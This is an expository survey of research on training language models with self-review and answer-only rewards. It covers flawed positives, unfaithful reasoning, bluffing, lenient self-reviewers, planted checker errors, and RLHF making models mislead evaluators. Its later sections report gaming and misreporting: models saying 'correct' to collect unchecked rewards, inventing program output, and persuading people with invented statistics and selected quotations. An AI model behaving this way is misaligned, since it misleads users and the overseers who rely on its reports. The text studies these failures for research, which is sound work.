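There are 100,000 strings of five digits. Finding a correct one takes about 10 bits of information if 100 are correct and 16.6 if only one is. Working out one digit supplies 3.3 bits, so five such steps are enough, whereas rejecting one wrong string supplies almost none. When only one string is correct, guessing hardly ever earns a reward, so training favours derivation more clearly.

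By this account, the mixture helped because the new tasks made a poor strategy ineffective, not simply because they were new. In a control experiment that supports this, Pang and Wang gave the narrow copy about twice as many different programs, all still with several possible inputs, and its results on harder tasks did not improve. Derivation became more common when they shortened the maximum response from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000, or when they ruled out certain digits in the input, even though neither change added another kind of task.

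When tasks with a single correct input made up three-quarters of the training, the model used derivation most often but was less accurate than with an even split. Pang and Wang examined 128 hard tasks on which models trained on different mixtures disagreed. The model trained on the larger share of single-answer tasks made mistakes in carrying out its strategy on 33% of them, compared with 24% for the even split. In one case it set up the right equations, solved the first few, wrote that the rest could be solved "similarly", and gave wrong answers. It had also had less practice at finding several solutions, and sometimes gave too few.

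All of these results come from one base model. Pang and Wang judged two other models unsuitable for studying the effect because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27% on the familiar tasks and Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 98% after 20 updates. With self-review, tasks that discourage guessing can improve the strategy only if the reviewer rejects the wrong guesses.

### From general advice to a particular solution

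Another way to encourage general habits is to change how the model writes its training solutions. Peng, Xia and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReGenesis* that methods such as STaR transfer poorly because their solutions are too closely tied to the training tasks. The model can learn to copy the pattern of its initial worked examples without learning why the pattern works.

ReGenesis starts from general guidelines for reasoning. The model adapts a guideline to the problem, turns it into an outline, and then writes the full solution. For instance, advice to divide a problem into parts might become a plan to calculate the cost of each item and then add the costs, which the model then carries out. The training data consist of the resulting solutions.

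Peng and colleagues report that earlier methods lowered performance on six tasks outside the training domains by about 4.6% on average, while ReGenesis raised it by about 6.1%. This suggests that the way its training solutions are written can make a model specialise, and that adding domains isn't the only remedy. Wan and colleagues similarly found that an abstract description of a problem helps a model solve it, but ReGenesis uses general advice to produce training data.

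### Verdicts in different domains

When a training loop covers more domains, the model has to judge solutions in all of them. Lee and Liang ran Self-Verified Distillation separately on mathematics, science and coding, so their results show how much the model's verdicts contributed in each. Besides testing the full method, they trained copies of Qwen3-4B on unfiltered solutions and on data from nine settings, which varied how many solutions the model wrote per problem and how often it repeated each check. The table gives average gains on two new tests per domain.

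| | Mathematics | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain without filtering | +2.4 | +3.3 | −1.6 |
| Gain with eight solutions and five repeats of each check | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |
| Filtered runs that beat the unfiltered run | 8 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

The larger gains in the paper's summary, such as 16.7 points in mathematics, are sums over two tests.

In coding, the model became worse when it trained on everything it wrote, and every version of the filter helped. In science, more than half of the filtered runs did worse than the unfiltered one. The highlighted gain of 5.6 points may be partly luck. Lee and Liang kept the science validation tests separate from the final tests, and the setting that scored best in validation gained only 2.3 points on the final tests. Song and colleagues had found almost no generation-verification gap on factual questions, and many of the science questions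 also depend on facts.

The method also improved the average score in all three domains for a smaller and a larger Qwen3 model. The 8B model gained 4.6 points in mathematics, 2.7 in science and 5.0 in coding, while the 0.6B model gained 3.2, 4.4 and 2.1. However, the 0.6B model may have learned little more in science than how to give a valid answer. Its score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 16.7% to 26.4%, and guessing among the four options gives 25%.

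Lee and Liang tested each trained model only in its own domain, so their experiments show that the same procedure can work in several domains, but not that training in one domain helps in another.

### Specialising on purpose

A user who needs only one domain may want specialisation if training on that domain brings the largest gain there. Li and colleagues tested this with WIST, their web-based method, which is not a closed loop.

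After training on medicine, average accuracy on three medical tests rose by 1.8 points for Qwen3-4B-Base, 14.8 for the 8B model and 10.0 for the 14B model. After 50 training steps on physics, the 4B model's score on PhyBench rose from 4.7 to 10.0 out of 100. PhyBench gives partial credit for formulas that resemble the correct one, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the model solved more problems. The main results for each field cover only tests in that field, so they don't show whether the models got worse in others.

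WIST's training on mathematics shows the effect on other subjects more clearly. The table shows averages over seven mathematics tests and four broader tests of knowledge and reasoning. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran R-Zero, a closed loop in which the model invents its own problems and earns rewards when its answers agree.

| | Mathematics, 4B | Broader tests, 4B | Mathematics, 8B | Broader tests, 8B |
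|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.6% | 27.6% | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| R-Zero | 46.1% | 31.1% | 50.7% | 36.5% |
| WIST | 48.6% | 33.6% | 52.2% | 37.0% |

Training aimed at mathematics therefore raised the broader scores too, even in the closed loop. Some of the gain may come from learning the answer format, because these were base models, and some may come from mathematical questions in the broader tests. Still, the results are evidence against the claim that narrow training teaches only tricks specific to its domain.

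Such training is also limited to questions whose answers a program can compare. WIST discards other questions and penalises the model for writing them. In medicine, this favours questions with one short answer over questions about weighing several acceptable treatments. The model can therefore train on many domains but practise the same narrow kind of question in each.

### Variety and the amount of data

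Adding domains usually adds problems as well, so an improvement could come from either. A few of these experiments help separate the two. Pang and Wang trained their narrow and mixed copies for the same number of updates, so the mixed copy's advantage on digit strings did not come from more training. However, all their tasks were about reversing programs, so they differed from each other much less than mathematics differs from medicine.

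More data without more variety can reduce the gain from training. In mathematics, Lee and Liang compared training on one approved solution per problem with training on all approved solutions. The larger set produced a gain of 4.9 points, compared with 8.4 for the smaller one. Problems with many approved solutions take up more of the larger set, and these are likely the ones the model already solves easily. Keeping one solution per problem spreads the training more evenly across problems.

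Li and colleagues varied the number of topics within mathematics while keeping training at 50 steps. A coarse division of the field gave about 40 topics, and they found that finer divisions, which gave many more, trained the model better. But choosing topics at random worked less well than favouring those where the model was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so variety was most useful when the model could learn something from the added problems.

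Studies of self-review across distant domains have not separated the effect of adding domains from the effect of adding problems. A larger training set can also make collapse more likely, as it did in He and colleagues' runs. A clean experiment would keep the number of problems and updates fixed, change only the number of domains, and repeat each run with several seeds.

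## How correct answers come to rest on wrong reasoning

A reward that depends only on the final answer gives the same score to a sound solution and to a flawed positive, which reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from the 2024 AIME. Alice chooses a set A of positive integers, and Bob lists every finite set of positive integers whose largest element belongs to A. Bob's list has 2,024 sets, and the task is to find the sum of the elements of A.

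If 4 is in A, Bob lists the sets whose largest element is 4. Each contains 4 and any selection from 1, 2 and 3, so there are 2³ = 8 of them. In general, a number a in A adds 2^(a−1) sets to the list. The only way to write 2,024 as a sum of different powers of 2 is 1,024 + 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8. A is therefore {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11}, and its elements add to 55.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 55. It began by subtracting 1 from each count to exclude the empty set, although a set that contains a is never empty. No choice of A satisfies the resulting equation, so correct work from that point on could not have produced an answer. Instead, the model tried sets of the form {1, 2, …, n} and settled on the numbers from 1 to 10, although its own calculation had just ruled them out. These also add up to 55, so the final answer was correct despite both mistakes.

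In training, both solutions would earn the full reward, so GRPO would make both more probable. The model would learn the needless subtraction and the guess along with the right answer. STaR's filter had the same weakness when it accepted justifications that the model wrote after being given the answer.

### How often it happens

Three models wrote solutions to DAPO problems, and Ding and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, read the ones with correct answers. It judged the reasoning flawed in 20% to 40% of them. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, used Claude as the judge and found a similar share, 26%, in solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

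Such figures depend on how strict the judge is. On a test set with known labels, Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught 98% of the flawed positives, but 31% of the solutions it called flawed were sound. Ding and colleagues found that models like this often objected to minor issues such as unsimplified fractions.

Ye and colleagues describe the problem with a short formula. Suppose a share α of a model's attempts is sound and always reaches the right answer, and an unsound attempt reaches it with probability ε. Then:

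accuracy = α + (1 − α)ε

share of correct answers that are flawed = (1 − α)ε / accuracy

Suppose flawed attempts reach the right answer 10% of the time (ε = 10%). If only 10% of attempts are sound, the model is right 19% of the time, and 47% of its correct answers rest on flawed reasoning. If 80% of attempts are sound, that share falls to about 2%. Flawed reasoning should therefore account for the largest share of correct answers on problems the model rarely solves. Ding and colleagues found this pattern. Lucky guesses are also easier on multiple-choice questions, such as those in GPQA-Diamond. After ordinary reinforcement learning, 46% of a 32B model's correct answers on that benchmark were flawed, compared with 16% on the 2024 AIME.

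When Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, its accuracy rose throughout, but the share of flawed positives stayed near 30% rather than falling as expected. One likely reason is that a reward based only on the final answer makes sound and flawed solutions to a problem more common together, as the majority vote does in He and colleagues' theorem.

### Useful early, harmful later

Ding and colleagues think flawed positives help at the start of training. On a hard problem, they may be the only solutions that earn a reward, so without them the model would learn nothing from that problem. When the team treated flawed positives as wrong answers from the beginning, scores on the 2024 AIME rose more slowly at first but ended higher.

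Their method, FAPO, is meant to get both benefits. It gives a sound solution a reward of 1, a flawed positive 0 and a wrong answer −1. GRPO compares each solution with the rest of its group, so the effect on flawed positives changes as the model improves. The table shows the advantages in two invented groups of eight solutions.

| Group and reward | Sound | Flawed positive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
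| 2 sound, 2 flawed, 4 wrong: answer only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 sound, 2 flawed, 4 wrong: FAPO | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 4 sound, 2 flawed, 2 wrong: answer only | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 sound, 2 flawed, 2 wrong: FAPO | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

With FAPO, training makes flawed positives more probable as long as wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, and less probable afterwards.

Ding and colleagues used labels from Qwen3-32B to train a 4B model to locate the first wrong step in a solution. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B with and without the penalty.

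| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, answer only | 38.9% | 29.5% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy, FAPO | 42.4% | 33.5% | 53.1% |
| Correct answers judged flawed, answer only | 15.5% | 10.9% | 45.7% |
| Correct answers judged flawed, FAPO | 7.1% | 1.7% | 42.0% |
| Flawed in a human check, answer only | 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Flawed in a human check, FAPO | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

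The gain in accuracy is the more convincing result. It also appeared on two other mathematics tests and one programming test, and the average across all six tests rose from 51.0% to 54.8%. The drop in flawed positives is harder to interpret because Qwen3-32B both supplied the detector's training labels and judged the outcome, so the trained model may partly have learned to write solutions that Qwen3-32B accepts. People also checked some of the solutions and found 9 flawed ones in 60, down from 15 in 60, but that drop could be due to chance.

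Ding and colleagues found that a 7B model did better when training began penalizing flawed positives sooner, which also weakens the case for being lenient early on. The model scored 32.1 without any penalty. It scored 34.6 when the penalty began once sound solutions were twice as common as wrong answers, 36.8 when it began once they were equally common, and 39.6 when it began once sound solutions were half as common, the earliest start in the comparison.

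### Reasoning that the answer does not need

A model can also write reasoning that has little to do with how it reached its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces one test of whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning and another of whether a reader could get the answer from that reasoning.

For the first, causal importance, they cut the reasoning off after each token and make the model answer at once. They compare the probability it then gives to its eventual answer with the probability after the full reasoning:

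causal importance = average over all cut-off points k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here pₖ is the probability of the answer after k tokens, and p_T is the probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. A score near zero means the model's answer was already fixed before it wrote any reasoning.

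For the second test, sufficiency, Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini. That model follows the reasoning to an answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The solution scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Yu and colleagues note that the test is lenient, since reasoning can pass without containing every necessary step. Neither test checks whether the steps are true.

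When Qwen2.5-3B was trained with answer-only rewards on 40 kinds of problem from Reasoning Gym, one at a time, causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18. In one extreme case, a trained model's reasoning on a number puzzle consisted of the words "reasoning process here", copied from its instructions.

Many of these problems may not require written reasoning. Yu and colleagues trained other copies of the model to answer without written reasoning. On problems where both scores had ended below 0.15, these copies did about as well as the ones that reasoned, with an average difference of five percentage points. On problems where at least one score was high, the copies that reasoned did better by 18 points.

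On the hardest problems in MATH, by contrast, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, and both scores also rose. The table compares these problems with eight Reasoning Gym tasks that Yu and colleagues selected because both scores had ended near zero. For those eight tasks, they also tried fine-tuning the model on 64 solutions by a stronger model, o3-mini, before reinforcement learning. Values for the eight tasks are approximate.

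| | Before | After reinforcement learning | With 64 worked solutions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight tasks, causal importance | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Eight tasks, sufficiency | 0.2 | below 0.1 | 0.65 |
| Hardest MATH problems, causal importance | 0.23 | 0.51 | – |
| Hardest MATH problems, sufficiency | 0.23 | 0.42 | – |

In Reasoning Gym, too, both scores rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Answer-only training therefore seems to produce useful reasoning mainly when the model can't learn the task without it. Low causal importance is a problem for self-review even if every step is true, because the reviewer is checking text that had little effect on the answer.

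### Errors that leave the argument standing

Counting every solution with a wrong step can exaggerate how often correct answers rest on wrong reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which each answered the same 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained a reasoning error.

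| Role of the error | Solutions |
|---|---|
| In an approach the model abandoned, or repaired before the end | 8 |
| In a side remark | 7 |
| A numerical or algebraic slip that did not change the answer | 7 |
| In the argument for the answer | 2 |

Only two errors undermined the argument. One question asked, in part, whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but amplitude is a different quantity. The frequency does go down, because the mute adds mass. The other question required counting the values in a spectrum that lie below 14. The model wrongly claimed that two of the values were identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both lie below 14, so the count was still right.

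By this measure, about 1% of the correct answers rested on a bad argument, far fewer than the 20% to 40% that Ding and colleagues counted as flawed. Part of the difference is that Yeadon and colleagues tested much stronger models. They also removed multiple-choice questions and did not count a plausible claim as an error just because the model didn't justify it. The smaller models in the other studies often guessed or skipped steps, and a judge looking for unreliable reasoning would object to both.

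The labels are uncertain too. Physicists examined 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models debated all of them. On the solutions both groups examined, they agreed 95.6% of the time about whether the final answer was correct, but only 79.3% of the time about whether the reasoning contained an error. When both named a first wrong step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time. The lead author settled 16 of the 24 labels for solutions with correct answers but errors in the reasoning, without seeing which group had proposed which label. Everyone involved could consult the reference answer, which may have made subtle errors behind correct answers easier to miss. The figure of 1% is a rough estimate because there were so few cases and so much disagreement, but it shows that a solution can contain a false step and still justify its answer.

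### When a bluff pays

A reward for correct answers also affects whether a model answers "I don't know". If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right still scores higher on average than "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead scores −λ, an answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)λ on average, which is more than zero only if λ is below p/(1 − p). That limit is 0.25 for a model that is right 20% of the time and about 2.3 for one that is right 70% of the time.

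Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study a general version of this choice. One response pays an amount b for certain. The other is an attempt that pays r if a checker accepts it, which happens with probability p. They predict that reinforcement learning favours the attempt when

p × r / b > 1

In one experiment, a small model answered school-level word problems and could say "I don't know" for a guaranteed outcome. Before training, it was right about 70% of the time. Wrong answers carried a penalty to discourage guessing. With a penalty of about 3, the model kept answering, but a penalty of about 9 was too high, and it said "I don't know" even on problems it could solve.

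Bluffing appears in experiments where a model is certain to be rewarded for a claim that nobody checks. For example, a model has to say whether a program is correct. Tests can show that a program is faulty but not that it is correct, so the model receives a reward of b whenever it says "correct". If it says "buggy", it must supply an input, and it receives r only if the program fails on that input. Suppose b is 0.5, r is 1 and the model finds such an input for 40% of the faulty programs it tries to expose. On a faulty program, an honest attempt then earns 0.4 on average, while saying "correct" always earns 0.5.

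Practice can reverse this, because honest attempts earn more reward than bluffs once the model succeeds more than half the time. But the model has to improve before bluffing crowds out the attempts it learns from, hence the "race" in the title. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov compared a real checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate, so that getting better brought no extra reward. They ran nine matched pairs of runs in which bluffing earned more at the start. The model ended at least 60% honest in five of the nine runs with the checker, but at most 20% honest in every run with the lottery.

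When honest attempts earned more reward than bluffing at the start, no run ended in bluffing in any of seven combinations of model and task. Some runs became less honest for a while first, because learning to call working programs correct also made the model more likely to call faulty ones correct. The same effect works in reverse if honest attempts earn too much reward. When p × r / b was 3, two code models learned to call working programs buggy. The share of working programs they recognised as correct fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other.

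The models that ended up bluffing still contained the relevant information. Before training on a logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to identify true claims from the model's internal activations. After training, the same classifier still separated true from false claims well in all ten models that had collapsed into bluffing.

These experiments used models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and rewards designed to leave one verdict unchecked. But the same imbalance could arise in self-review, because a reviewer can often prove a solution wrong by pointing to a false step, while finding no mistake doesn't prove the solution right.

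### Rewarding the steps

One remedy is to reward the reasoning itself. A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution, and researchers often add its average score to the reward for the final answer. Ye and colleagues argue that this is unreliable because the process reward model learns from a fixed collection of solutions and misjudges unfamiliar ones that the language model produces during its own training. The language model can then earn high scores without reasoning better.

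Ding and colleagues observed an example when they set the reward equal to the share of steps that came before the first detected error. The model began to leave out any step it had low confidence in, so its solutions became a series of safe statements with gaps between them. Its scores rose faster than usual at first and then stalled.

Ye and colleagues therefore use the step scores only to decide which solutions to train on. Their method, PROF, works as follows.

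1. The model writes more solutions to each problem than the training needs.
2. A program marks the final answers, and a process reward model scores every step.
3. Among the solutions with correct answers, PROF keeps those with the highest average step scores.
4. Among those with wrong answers, it keeps either a random selection or the ones with the lowest step scores.
5. It keeps as even a balance of right and wrong answers as possible, and GRPO trains on this selection using the answer reward alone.

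In a test on solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the filter dropped the lower-scoring half of the correct answers, which included 66% of those with flawed reasoning. Dropping half at random would have removed about 50% of them. The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning fell from 26% to about 18%, but the filter also discarded about 44% of the sound solutions. Ye and colleagues report that PROF still improved accuracy by almost two points over the alternatives with the same amount of compute.

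Both methods rely on a judge that can recognise bad steps. FAPO gives its detector the reference answer, but this may help less than expected. Yeadon and colleagues found no sign that having the reference answer helped eight other models detect errors in solutions with correct answers.

Penalising every false step has a drawback for self-review, because a strict detector would count a solution as a flawed positive even if the model noticed and corrected its mistake. In Yeadon and colleagues' sample, a third of the errors behind correct answers were either later corrected or part of abandoned approaches. Ding and colleagues accept this drawback because they regard answers that depend on long self-correction as undesirable once a model can solve the problem directly. Solutions became shorter under FAPO. But a reward that discourages visible corrections may hinder efforts to teach a model to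 catch its own mistakes.

Yu and colleagues added either causal importance or sufficiency to the reward. Either addition raised both scores and left accuracy about the same. The gains in sufficiency remained in a stricter test that removed restatements of the question, so the model had not just learned to copy the question into its reasoning. Calculating causal importance requires only the model's own probabilities, so even a closed loop could use it as a reward. But a model can depend heavily on wrong reasoning, and this reward would not discourage that.

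### Reasoning that another model can finish

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness* (not Ye and colleagues' paper with the same main title), test whether a smaller model can build on a solution's steps, without judging the steps themselves. Their method, RLTR, cuts off the solution at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and gives the first part to the smaller model to finish. The original model earns one reward for its own answer and another if the smaller model reaches the reference answer. The idea is that clear and correct reasoning should be useful to another model.

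Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 3,000 problems from MATH, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct finished the solutions. The table compares the result with answer-only training, both for single answers and for a majority vote among 64 answers.

| | Before | Answer only | RLTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, single answer | 71.0% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| MATH500, vote | 82.6% | 82.2% | 84.2% |
| GSM8K, single answer | 89.1% | 89.4% | 92.0% |
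| GSM8K, vote | 93.3% | 92.9% | 94.2% |
| AIME 2024, single answer | 9.8% | 11.6% | 14.8% |
| AIME 2024, vote | 16.7% | 18.9% | 21.1% |
| AMC 2023, single answer | 46.2% | 52.8% | 53.5% |
| AMC 2023, vote | 60.8% | 61.7% | 67.5% |

On MATH500 and GSM8K, answer-only training improved single answers but slightly lowered the score of a vote among several answers, while RLTR raised both. In the paper's summary, RLTR beats answer-only training by 3.6 points on MATH500 in a vote among 64 answers, but in the detailed results the gain is 2.0 points with 64 answers and 3.6 with 16. RLTR also reached the same accuracy on MATH500 in about 40% as many training steps, though each step takes more computation because a second model must write a continuation.

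These scores measure accuracy and agreement, not whether the steps are sound. The smaller model may repair a mistake, or solve the problem without much help from the text it receives. A late cut can also make the test too easy. In the flawed solution to Alice and Bob's problem, both mistakes come before the last line. If the cut fell just after the model chose the numbers from 1 to 10, the smaller model would only have to add them to get 55, and the flawed reasoning would receive the full reward.

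## How a model learns to satisfy its reviewer with unsound arguments

A reviewer that reads the whole argument can reject a flawed positive, but training on its verdicts makes the model produce more of every kind of argument the reviewer approves, including unsound ones. Wrong solutions can pass review for three reasons. The reviewer may make errors from the start, for instance by never checking units. It may come to approve work it would once have rejected. Or the writing may become more persuasive, so that an unchanged reviewer misses more mistakes.

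This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training makes approved text more probable whatever the reason for the approval. The remedy depends on the cause, which a rising approval rate doesn't reveal. Researchers could find the cause by keeping copies of the model from before and after training and having each copy review wrong solutions written by both. The figures in this table are invented.

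| Share of wrong solutions approved | Reviewer before training | Reviewer after training |
|---|---|---|
| Written before training | 20% | 45% |
| Written after training | 35% | 65% |

In this example, the reviewer's original error rate is 20%. Leniency adds 25 percentage points, measured on the old solutions, and persuasion adds 15, measured with the old reviewer. Most of the experiments below measure only some of the values in such a table.

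### A reviewer that approves everything

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied leniency in a model that reviews how well it followed instructions. A user might ask for exactly three bullet points about Paris, without the word "travel". Another model turns the request into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The model in training writes a response and then answers the checklist questions about it, and its reward rises with the share it answers "yes". Dash and colleagues measured real progress with IFEval, a test on which a program can check every requirement.

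They describe two ways this loop can fail. One is that the writer and the reviewer share blind spots. The answers the model writes most easily may also be the ones it is most overconfident about as a reviewer. A reviewer can therefore do well on a general test but badly on the answers it judges in training.

An update can also raise the reward by changing the reviewer instead of the writer, since both use the same parameters. Suppose the model's answers meet 60% of the requirements, and the reviewer approves 95% of the requirements that are met and 20% of those that aren't. The average reward is 0.65. If the model learns to meet 70% of the requirements, the reward rises to about 0.73. It rises about as much if the writing stays the same and the reviewer starts approving 40% of the unmet requirements, so the reward doesn't favour the real improvement.

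In the extreme case, the reviewer approves every answer. All the answers to a request then earn the same reward, so GRPO has no training signal. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse". They trained Command R7B, a small Cohere model, on its own verdicts without safeguards, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

They tried three safeguards together:

- The model reviews each checklist item several times, which makes the verdicts less noisy.
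- It also trains as a reviewer, on examples with known labels and on its own recent answers where the votes were clear.
- A penalty makes yes verdicts less likely on answers that failed part of the checklist.

| Reviewer | Training steps | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 73.9% |
| The model itself, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| A fixed copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
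| The model itself, labelled examples and a weak penalty | 100 | 75.6% |
| The model itself, also trained on its recent answers | 100 | 76.3% |
| The same, with eight votes per item instead of three | 100 | 77.0% |
| A separate model with 20 billion parameters | 200 | 82.4% |
| A program that checks the rules | 200 | 87.2% |

The fixed copy shares the writer's blind spots but can't become more lenient, and training with it neither helped nor harmed the model. This suggests that the shared blind spots prevented improvement and growing leniency caused the damage, though the runs differed in length.

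With safeguards, the best gain was 3.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the separate reviewer. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so part of the smaller gain could be chance. The runs with safeguards also stopped after 100 steps, so they don't show whether the safeguards would prevent collapse in longer training. The method needs labelled examples for the reviewer, so the loop is no longer self-contained.

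He et al.'s models avoided collapse on Countdown without any safeguards, but the models' instructions spelled out a mechanical check. Many items on an instruction checklist, such as counting bullet points, are nearly as mechanical, so a reviewer can become lenient even on a task that looks easy to check.

### Which errors slow training and which ruin it

A reviewer with fixed standards can still spoil training if its errors follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a program that checks sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. With an accurate checker, the models improved from about 20% correct answers to about 90%.

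| The checker's mistake | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random wrong verdicts, at moderate rates | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Rejects right answers written in a common format | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Much slower progress |
| Approves wrong answers close to the right one | Stops at a lower level |
| Approves anything that contains the word "Certainly" | Stops at a lower level |
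| Approves anything that contains the word "python" | Falls almost to zero |

The checker did little lasting harm when it wrongly rejected good work, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejection. When it rejected answers in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat certain English words, which caused the program that identified the language to get it wrong. Both could then earn rewards for right answers again. But if a checker rejects every answer in some field, the model has no way around the rejection and nothing to learn from in that field.

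Wrongly approving bad work was more dangerous because training did not push the model away from it. With the "Certainly" checker, the model began its answers with that word and mostly still calculated properly, but it stopped improving once nearly every answer earned the reward. With the "python" checker, it learned to write a short program and then invent the program's output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054, but the right answer is 79.637.

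Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage:

C(t) = average of A\*(y) over all solutions y that contain the pattern t

A\* is the advantage a solution would have under an accurate checker. Suppose a model writes four solutions, two right and two wrong, so the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If a phrase appears in one right solution and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage is −1/3.

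In tests of many three-token trigger phrases on OLMo, common phrases led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a positive value could spread along with the correct behaviour and also end in a plateau, but those with a negative value tended to die out. A bad habit therefore has to be fairly common at the start to take over. This condition is easy to meet in self-review, because the reviewer's blind spots are likely to involve things the writer already does.

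The number of errors a checker made at the start poorly predicted the outcome. One checker approved answers within a fixed margin above or below the right one. Another allowed that margin on only one side, so it made strictly fewer mistakes, but it did more harm, especially to OLMo. When the margin covers both sides equally, a model whose answers vary does best by aiming at the right value. When the margin lies only above that value, aiming too high is safer, so the reward teaches the model to overestimate.

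When training had only stalled, using an accurate checker in one step out of ten was mostly enough to restore progress. Preventing the collapse caused by "python" required using it in every second step. The models usually kept the rewarded habit but learned to combine it with correct work. As a result, the flawed checker ended up approving everything, and the models learned only from the accurate checker's feedback.

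The planted errors were much simpler than a language model's blind spots, and the checker never changed. The experiments therefore show what patterned errors can do, but not which patterns a real reviewer has. Researchers could find some of those patterns by taking a small sample of solutions with trustworthy labels and looking for features that the wrongly approved ones share.

### When the judge has seen the earlier drafts

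A model's verdicts can diverge from human judgement even when the model isn't being trained. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays over five rounds. In each round, the model scored the essay against written criteria, commented on it, and rewrote it using the comments. Three people scored each version using the same criteria.

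At first the model's scores were close to the human scores. The model scored the essays higher after each revision, but the human scores stopped rising and fell at the end. The two sets of scores agreed well only on grammar and punctuation, where both kept rising. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but the gap from the human scores was smaller, and the later human scores rose too.

Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and the judge take the same shortcuts because they are the same model, but their comparison suggests this is only part of the explanation. They also gave each essay to a fresh copy of the judge, without the earlier drafts or comments, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. If the essays had simply exploited a weakness in the model, the fresh copy should have overrated them too.

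The shared history seems to have mattered more. The gap was clear when author and judge could see the same number of earlier rounds, and larger when that number was three rather than one. When one could see more rounds than the other, the gap was not statistically significant. The judge may have given credit for changes it had asked for, whether or not they improved the essay. On this evidence, a solution should go to a reviewer that hasn't seen the discussion behind it, as in Qi and colleagues' loop. However, the study used few essays and two models that are now old, and judging an essay is more subjective than judging a proof.

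### Persuading people

People can also approve wrong arguments, and much ordinary training depends on their approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict human ratings, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes a model right more often or only more convincing.

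In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. For this task, Wen and colleagues imitated human checking by rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests. Training barely changed how often the models were right in either task, but it changed the evaluators' judgements considerably.

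| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators could have answered half the questions correctly by guessing. In one case, the trained model's arguments brought their accuracy below 50%, from only slightly above it before training. The evaluators had three minutes, which is too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens carefully, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

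The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used invented statistics or selected quotations that looked relevant. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, only the trained model's program passed all of an evaluator's tests, even though it passed just 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's program passed 58.3%.

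Wen and colleagues call the effect unintended, meaning that the developers didn't aim for it. They make no claim about what the model intended, and the result can be explained without one, because a reward for passing two easy tests favours programs that pass easy tests.

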